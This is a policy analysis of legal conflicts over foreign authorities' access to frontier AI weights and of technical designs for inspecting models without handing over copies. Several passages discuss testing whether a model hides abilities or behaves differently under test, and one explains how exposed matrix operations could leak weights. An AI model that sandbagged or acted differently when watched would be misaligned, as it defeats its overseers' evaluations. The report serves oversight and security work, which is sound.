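A foreign customer can query a model hosted in the United States without receiving its weights. BIS had long treated that kind of arrangement as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that they also must not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions ever since.

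The June letter treated remote access as a controlled release. According to Mayer Brown, it relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used Section 744.22 to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans.

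Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law because they are an identifiable item that someone can hand over. An export control on weights alone would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees, since ordinary customers never receive the weights. By the same reasoning, it would also affect a foreign inspector with white-box access.

The government could also treat the model's answers as exports. The statute's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters do not work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they worked. Mayer Brown adds that the letter never identified the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

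The broadest theory is that any use of the running model is an export. The advisory opinions count heavily against it, though BIS could reply that it wrote them about ordinary software, which could not break into a hospital's network on its own. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The vote is only modest evidence that BIS lacked this power, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale reports that BIS had argued for it, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

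BIS's November rule leaves the question open. The bureau now claims authority over remote use of chips in foreign data centres, partly by calling a change in how someone uses the chips a "transfer". WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports everything in the rule. Even if it does, the rule regulates computing hardware, so a court could accept it and still hold that a question typed in Berlin is not an export.

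| What a foreign authority receives | Is it an export? | Licence needed for an ally, if no letter is in force? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of unpublished weights | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| A chance to examine the weights on the developer's premises | Probably, if the inspector can read them | Probably not |
| API access, with or without safeguards | Disputed | No |
| Unpublished technical documents | Usually | Rarely |

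In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, a company that used Anthropic's Fable 5 and had employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the June directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. No judgment appears to be public. The suit faced two obstacles regardless of its merits. First, Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law that normally lets people challenge federal agencies in court, so the company had to show something closer to a complete lack of authority. Second, once Fable was available again, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

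### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids people to give certain information to foreign courts or authorities. France's 1968 statute, as amended in 1980, contains two main bans. French companies and residents may not give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information if doing so would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. More broadly, nobody may request or supply such information as evidence for foreign legal proceedings, except through a treaty such as the Hague Evidence Convention. Model weights are technical information, so the statute covers them whether or not they count as software.

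If an American regulator asked Mistral for its safety records, France's blocking statute would require the company to report the request to a unit of the French economy ministry. Since 2022 that unit has had one month to say whether the statute applies. Breaking the law can bring six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. Prosecutions are very rare, which is partly why American judges often order French companies to produce documents despite the statute. The best-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit.

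The law would not help Mistral against the European Commission, because it is subject to international agreements and EU law takes precedence over French law in any case.

China's version, Article 36 of its Data Security Law, bans unapproved disclosure of data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies, with no exception for urgent cases or unimportant data. An organisation that breaks it risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about US$140,000), or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious. The law does not define "law enforcement", so DeepSeek could argue that it needs Beijing's permission before answering the EU's AI Office. That argument would be awkward for weights DeepSeek has already put on the internet, but much stronger for the training records and internal test results it keeps in China.

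Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 also lets a minister forbid a company from giving a foreign court or authority commercial documents held outside the requesting country, if the demand infringes British jurisdiction or harms national security. The United States has no general blocking statute, but a letter like the one of 12 June has much the same effect.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

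Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from each other's companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, is typical. It bars all three governments from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the company's software into their markets. The clause was a response to practices like Russia's reviews of Western security software.

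These clauses still allow regulators to demand code in many circumstances. Under the North American agreement, a regulator or court can require a company to make its code available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The 2020 agreement between the EU and Britain lets courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators demand code. The Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024 protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

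None of the three mentions model weights, and the wording fits them badly. Source code consists of instructions that people can read, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. The North American text protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it, and a language model's source code contains almost nothing of what the model has learned. A developer could argue that the weights are the modern equivalent of source code because they determine what the software does, but a tribunal would probably conclude that the clause protects the program that runs the model, not the weights.

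The argument would be of little use against the EU anyway. The United States and the EU have no trade agreement with a source-code clause, so an American developer cannot invoke one against the AI Act. In 2023 the US government also withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text that other members settled on in 2024 does not include one. A British developer could invoke the agreement between Britain and the EU, but it would have to show that the online-safety exception and the agreement's general exceptions did not apply. An evaluation of one named model for systemic risk also differs greatly from a blanket condition for selling software.

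### Brussels orders access and Washington withholds a licence

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €1.5 billion from the EU. The Commission uses its power to evaluate models and orders the company to let three experts, all EU citizens, examine the weights of its newest model within 30 days through a secure session on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. The developer applied for a licence on the day the Commission's decision arrived, and BIS has not answered. Under a 1995 executive order, the government normally has 90 days to decide, so the European deadline may pass first.

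The developer cannot avoid American law by using a copy on a server in Frankfurt, because a letter like the June one also covers transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country.

| Choice | Likely cost in the EU | Likely cost in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Give access without a licence | None | Up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison for those who knowingly took part, civil fines, loss of the right to export |
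| Refuse until the licence arrives | A fine of up to €300 million, and in serious cases loss of the EU market for the model | None |
| Offer a narrower test | None if the Commission accepts, otherwise the same as refusing | A licence may be necessary for this too |
| Ask the EU courts to suspend the order | Legal fees, and the risk of losing | None |
| Withdraw the model from the EU | Up to €1.5 billion a year in sales, and perhaps a fine for having refused | None |

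Exclusion from the EU would cost up to five times the maximum fine every year:

€1,500,000,000 ÷ €300,000,000 = 5.

That is an upper limit, because the Commission would be restricting one model and the company could go on selling older ones.

A narrower test is the most promising alternative. The Commission could settle for API access, but that would also need a licence under the theory behind the June letter. It could also appoint American experts to examine the weights in California, since its rules set no nationality requirement. Showing controlled technology to an American in the United States is not normally an export. BIS might object that the experts were acting for the Commission, and its definition of a foreign person includes foreign governments and international organisations. The developer would want BIS's written view first, though BIS could probably give this faster than it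 could decide on a licence. The experts would then have to keep anything controlled out of their report.

When American judges face conflicting orders of this kind, they weigh them under the doctrine of comity, which means respect for another country's laws and interests. The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1987 decision on the Hague Evidence Convention, which involved the French blocking statute. A judge asks:

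- how important the material is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the material originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get the information
- which country's important interests would suffer more

Some courts also consider how much hardship the company would suffer and whether an order would be likely to work.

This test helps a judge decide whether to order disclosure that a foreign law forbids, for example if an American court wanted Mistral's records. The developer has the reverse problem, because a European Commission order would require disclosure that American law forbids. An American court trying the developer for an export offence would apply the export rules as they stand, and would not excuse the company even if the Commission's request was reasonable.

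The EU courts would have to decide how much weight to give the American ban, and they have no settled test. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters argued that the Commission could not fine them for fixing prices because US law allowed it. The Court of Justice found no conflict because US law permitted the practice but did not require it. The Court did not say what would happen if one country required what the other forbade, which is the developer's situation.

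In 2021, a US federal appeals court threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, because Chinese law had required them to do so. An EU court would not have to follow that decision, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

The company's conduct could matter as much as the doctrine. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit for failing to produce bank records, because Swiss law forbade disclosure and the company had tried in good faith to get permission. A similar argument is possible under the AI Act, because a fine requires intent or negligence. A company that applied for a licence at once, reported every step and offered alternatives could fairly argue that it showed neither. That argument would be much weaker if the company had welcomed the American letter as an excuse, particularly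 if its emails showed that it had asked for the letter.

The developer could also ask the General Court of the EU to suspend the order. It would have to show that it had a plausible case and risked serious harm that winning later could not undo. Such harm is easier to show for the disclosure of secrets than for the loss of money. In 2020 the court's president partly suspended a Commission demand for internal Facebook documents until the two sides had set up a secure data room for the most sensitive ones. The data room was in place before Facebook lost the main case in 2023.

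Most American developers would probably obey the US government, because their staff live in the United States and none of the European penalties includes prison. The Commission must know this, so it has good reason to ask for something that BIS would license, or to raise the matter directly with US officials. ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 ended in agreement, and a formal order would probably lead to similar negotiations with more at stake.

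### What Washington has said about foreign demands

The Trump administration has objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies since it took office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Later that month, Trump signed a memorandum on what he called overseas extortion of American companies, directing officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and policies. In August, he threatened countries that kept discriminatory digital rules with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips.

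The same month, Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to warn that they might be breaking US consumer protection law if they weakened the privacy or security of Americans' data to satisfy a foreign government. He named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. His argument concerned users' data, so it would apply more readily to a demand for chat logs than to one for model weights.

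In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative complained about the EU's treatment of American service companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European ones, naming Mistral among the possible targets. A Commission order against OpenAI could therefore lead to US fees or restrictions on a French company that had no part in it.

The US government does not object in principle to foreign demands for data. In November 2026, Marco Rubio told diplomats to counter criticism of the CLOUD Act, defending American access to data that other countries want to protect. The government also has not opposed every foreign test of an American model, since ENISA could hardly have received Mythos 5 if the government had objected. None of these statements deals with a formal order for access to weights.

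## Inspecting a model without giving away a copy

An authority that asks for a developer's weights usually wants to answer a question about the model, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. The authority can answer most of these questions while the weights stay with the developer.

### Which tests need which access

| Question | Access that is enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What can customers do with the model? | API access | The tester needs only the answers |
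| What could it do if someone defeated its safeguards? | Safeguards-off access, preferably with the model's written reasoning | Filters and refusals hide abilities |
| Do the safeguards work? | The public version, a safeguards-off version and the filters' responses | The tester can see whether the filter or the model stopped an answer |
| Does it hide abilities or behave differently in tests? | White-box access | The signs may appear only in internal signals or after further training |
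| Does the developer supervise its own AI agents properly? | Records and staff | The answer depends on the company's practices |

Questioning alone is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (the chance in n attempts is 1 − 0.9999^n). With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, although the model might express the same dangerous idea in other words. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals or trained it further, and found dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

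Even a full copy of the finished model would not answer some questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

None of the tests in the table requires the weights to leave the developer's servers. An evaluator would want a copy mainly because it distrusts the developer. It may want to hide its questions from the developer or avoid relying on the developer's tools. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to keep its own test questions secret.

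### Supervised inspection at the developer's site

An on-site inspection could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the questions to examine, and the developer vets the inspectors.
2. The inspectors work in the developer's offices on its computers. Their accounts open only the systems they need and expire automatically.
3. They test models, read internal records and interview staff.
4. The developer checks their report for secrets before publication.

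Anthropic began the most extensive known arrangement of this kind in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture probably limits white-box work, since a model's internal signals are hard to study without knowing how its parts fit together.

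Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's placements are temporary. Apollo Research is due to spend four months at the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols. No findings from these placements appear to be public yet.

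In an earlier investigation, after the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. A foreign authority with access to every record for only a week might learn little.

In this design, the developer keeps the logs and can see the inspectors' questions and results, so inspectors need their own record of what they did. Inspectors could leak what they remember, and a thief who took over an inspector's account could copy the weights if the account allowed downloads. A developer could mislead inspectors by providing a different version of the model, leaving out records or choosing which employees they meet. OpenAI chooses which employees some of its assessors meet. METR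 has proposed private interviews, which would make it easier for an employee to contradict what the developer says.

None of these evaluators acts for a foreign government. A foreign inspector would raise the same practical problems and might also need an American export licence.

### White-box tools over a remote connection

Suppose that British researchers want to know whether a model's internal signals change when it lies, but the developer doesn't want them in its offices. They could do the experiment remotely:

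1. They write a program that makes the model give true and false answers, records its activations and trains a probe (a simple classifier) to tell the two apart.
2. They try the program on a small open-weight model.
3. They send it to the developer's server, which checks that it uses only permitted operations and runs it on the closed model.
4. The server returns the probe's accuracy and keeps the recordings.

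The researchers see the results they asked for, while the developer sees their program and, unless the authority can make it turn logging off, keeps the logs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already lets researchers run similar experiments on large open-weight models. No developer appears to have publicly tested the design on a closed frontier model.

Badly designed tools could give away the weights, however. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. If researchers can set the list and read the exact result, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else returns one column of the table. For a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, 10,000 such lists reveal everything in it:

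10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 weights.

Someone could repeat this for other tables, but would have to send out about as much data as the tables contain. A limit on output is therefore a strong protection. At 1 gigabyte a day, extracting the 2 terabytes of a one-trillion-parameter model would take:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

The limit would allow the probe experiment, which needs to return only a few numbers. It would not protect small secrets such as the model's size.

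Preventing cheating by the developer is harder, since the developer could run the program on a safer model or change the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes emerging techniques that may detect large changes in weights from a model's answers alone, but says researchers do not yet understand the techniques' limits well enough. Researchers could also repeat some questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, which might expose a crude substitution.

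### Hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other

The encrypted hardware that protects weights in a foreign data centre can also protect an evaluator's questions. This protected environment is a secure enclave. OpenMined, an American non-profit, makes software called PySyft that lets two organisations share one. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. This gives it one special power, to switch the machine off.
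2. Each side asks the machine for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares it with the version they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the program that runs them. The evaluator uploads its questions and its own program.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide secret parts of its own code if PySyft's tools confirm that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
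5. Once both approve, the machine runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them, and shuts down.

If everything works, the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Britain's AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. A shared log let both sides review every action. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but the machine needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that:

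71 ÷ 1,683 ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent.

People spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving the code, with everyone on the same call and no real secrets to argue about.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two pilots of double-blind evaluation, in which the developer keeps its model private and the tester keeps its questions private. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method could be particularly important for sensitive tests by government bodies. Both pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a national institute outside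 the United States, tested the American company's closed model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor the model's scores in the Google pilots. They show that the procedure can work, but not that it found anything an ordinary test would have missed. They also acknowledge three gaps in the protection:

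- Google could not replace all of its proprietary code with open-source code, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services verified the machine's signed statement about its software.

Google also owned the cloud and the model. The evaluators had better protection than a contract alone would give them, but they still had to trust the company they were testing.

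No one has shown that the method works on the largest models either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a one-trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* said in January that the method would have to become significantly more efficient to handle frontier models. Trask and colleagues now put the slowdown at less than 5 per cent and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle. The 5 per cent figure comes from Nvidia's work on the chip, so it may not hold for a large cluster. The 2024 report also warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal secrets about the model.

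Weights could leak through a software flaw or a program that disguises them as test results. Someone with physical access to the machine might also extract its keys, as TEE.fail demonstrated. That mainly endangers the developer's weights if the government houses the machine, but it endangers the government's questions if the developer does. A site that both sides guard would be safer for both.

The developer could also load a weaker or better-behaved model into the enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the code and weights in the enclave match those the developer uses in training or sells to customers. The machines that serve customers would also need to produce trustworthy fingerprints of the code and weights they run.

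NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners. It has not announced using this method to test a frontier model.

### A government facility that holds a copy

If a government insists on its own copy, the two sides could handle it as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the software needed to run them.
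2. The facility loads them onto computers with no internet connection.
3. Government evaluators run whatever tests they like, including further training.
4. The facility erases the weights while the developer's staff watch.

When the government holds the model at its own facility, it sees the whole model and keeps the logs, while the developer sees only what the government chooses to share. This design is the best for keeping test questions secret, but it also carries the greatest risk of a leak. An employee could copy the weights, hackers could break in, or ministers could order the facility to pass the weights on. Even if the developer's staff watch the government erase its disks, they can't rule out another copy.

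A government that holds the weights could still get misleading test results. The developer could deliver a version trained to behave well, or leave out tools that make the model more capable. To check for this, the government would have to compare its copy with the product customers use.

No such facility for a closed frontier model is publicly known. AISI has gained some of the necessary skills by testing Chinese models, but their weights were already published, so a leak would not matter. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security of its tests for dangerous capabilities, describing recent improvements and remaining work. A government with less experience would probably have more to do before a developer could reasonably trust it with a copy.

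| Design | Depth of test | Risk of losing the weights | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the developer's site | Deep, and the only one that covers staff and company practices | Low if inspectors cannot download files | In use with private evaluators |
| Remote white-box tools | Deep for the model itself | Low with a strict output limit, high without one | In use on open-weight models |
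| Secure enclave | Questions and answers so far, white-box tests in principle | Low against ordinary thieves, higher if a hostile state holds the machine | Pilots on small models |
| Government facility with a copy | Deepest for the version delivered | Highest | No known case with a closed frontier model |

Most foreign authorities would do best to inspect the model on site and use an enclave for the few questions that must stay secret. A government facility allows deeper inspection, but this is mainly useful when the government needs to retrain the model on material it cannot show the developer, and an enclave might eventually allow such retraining too.

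### Inspection between states that distrust each other

Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. For model evaluations, each state would need to know that it was testing the right model, that its secrets were safe and that the tests measured what they were meant to. In 2024, they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The TEE.fail attack a year later gave them more reason for doubt.

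One of their proposals is a data centre that both states trust not to leak. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a developer's declared work there and compare the results. Another is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of their other ideas needed years of research.

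Physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and interview staff, and whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument would detect. But the two researchers assume that both governments want an agreement and play a major role in AI development. A regulator that makes demands of one foreign company offers nothing in return, so the company's home state has much less reason to let the regulator's inspectors in.

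### Can a state trust hardware from the other side?

A state that distrusts a developer has good reason to distrust the developer's testing tools. Governments already suspect foreign chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. The enclaves in OpenMined's pilots ran on chips from American companies, and nobody outside those companies can fully inspect the chips' lowest-level software. Trask and colleagues reply that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one victim. That addresses suspicion of the cloud company, but not of a chipmaker acting on its government's orders.

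Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Inspectors wanted to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design, so researchers developed instruments that measure radiation and display only "pass" or "fail". To prevent either side from rigging the instrument, the two sides can design it together and build several copies. The inspectors then choose one at random for the measurement and take the others apart.

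The same method could work for the machines in an AI test. Suppose the developer supplies ten machines and has rigged one. If the inspectors choose one at random for the test and dismantle the other nine, they have a 90 per cent chance of dismantling the rigged one. That is a strong deterrent if they can recognise the change, which is realistic for an added circuit board but much harder for an alteration inside a chip. The method also would not help if the manufacturer had built the same weakness into all ten and the inspectors could not find it.

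The state can check some results without trusting the hardware. It can include questions to which it already knows the model's answers, or compare the results with those from an ordinary customer account. These checks can catch a developer that falsifies results, but not one that secretly copies the questions. For its most sensitive questions, a suspicious state may still want a copy of the weights on machines it chose. It would then no longer need the developer's hardware, but would still have to trust that the developer had delivered the right model.
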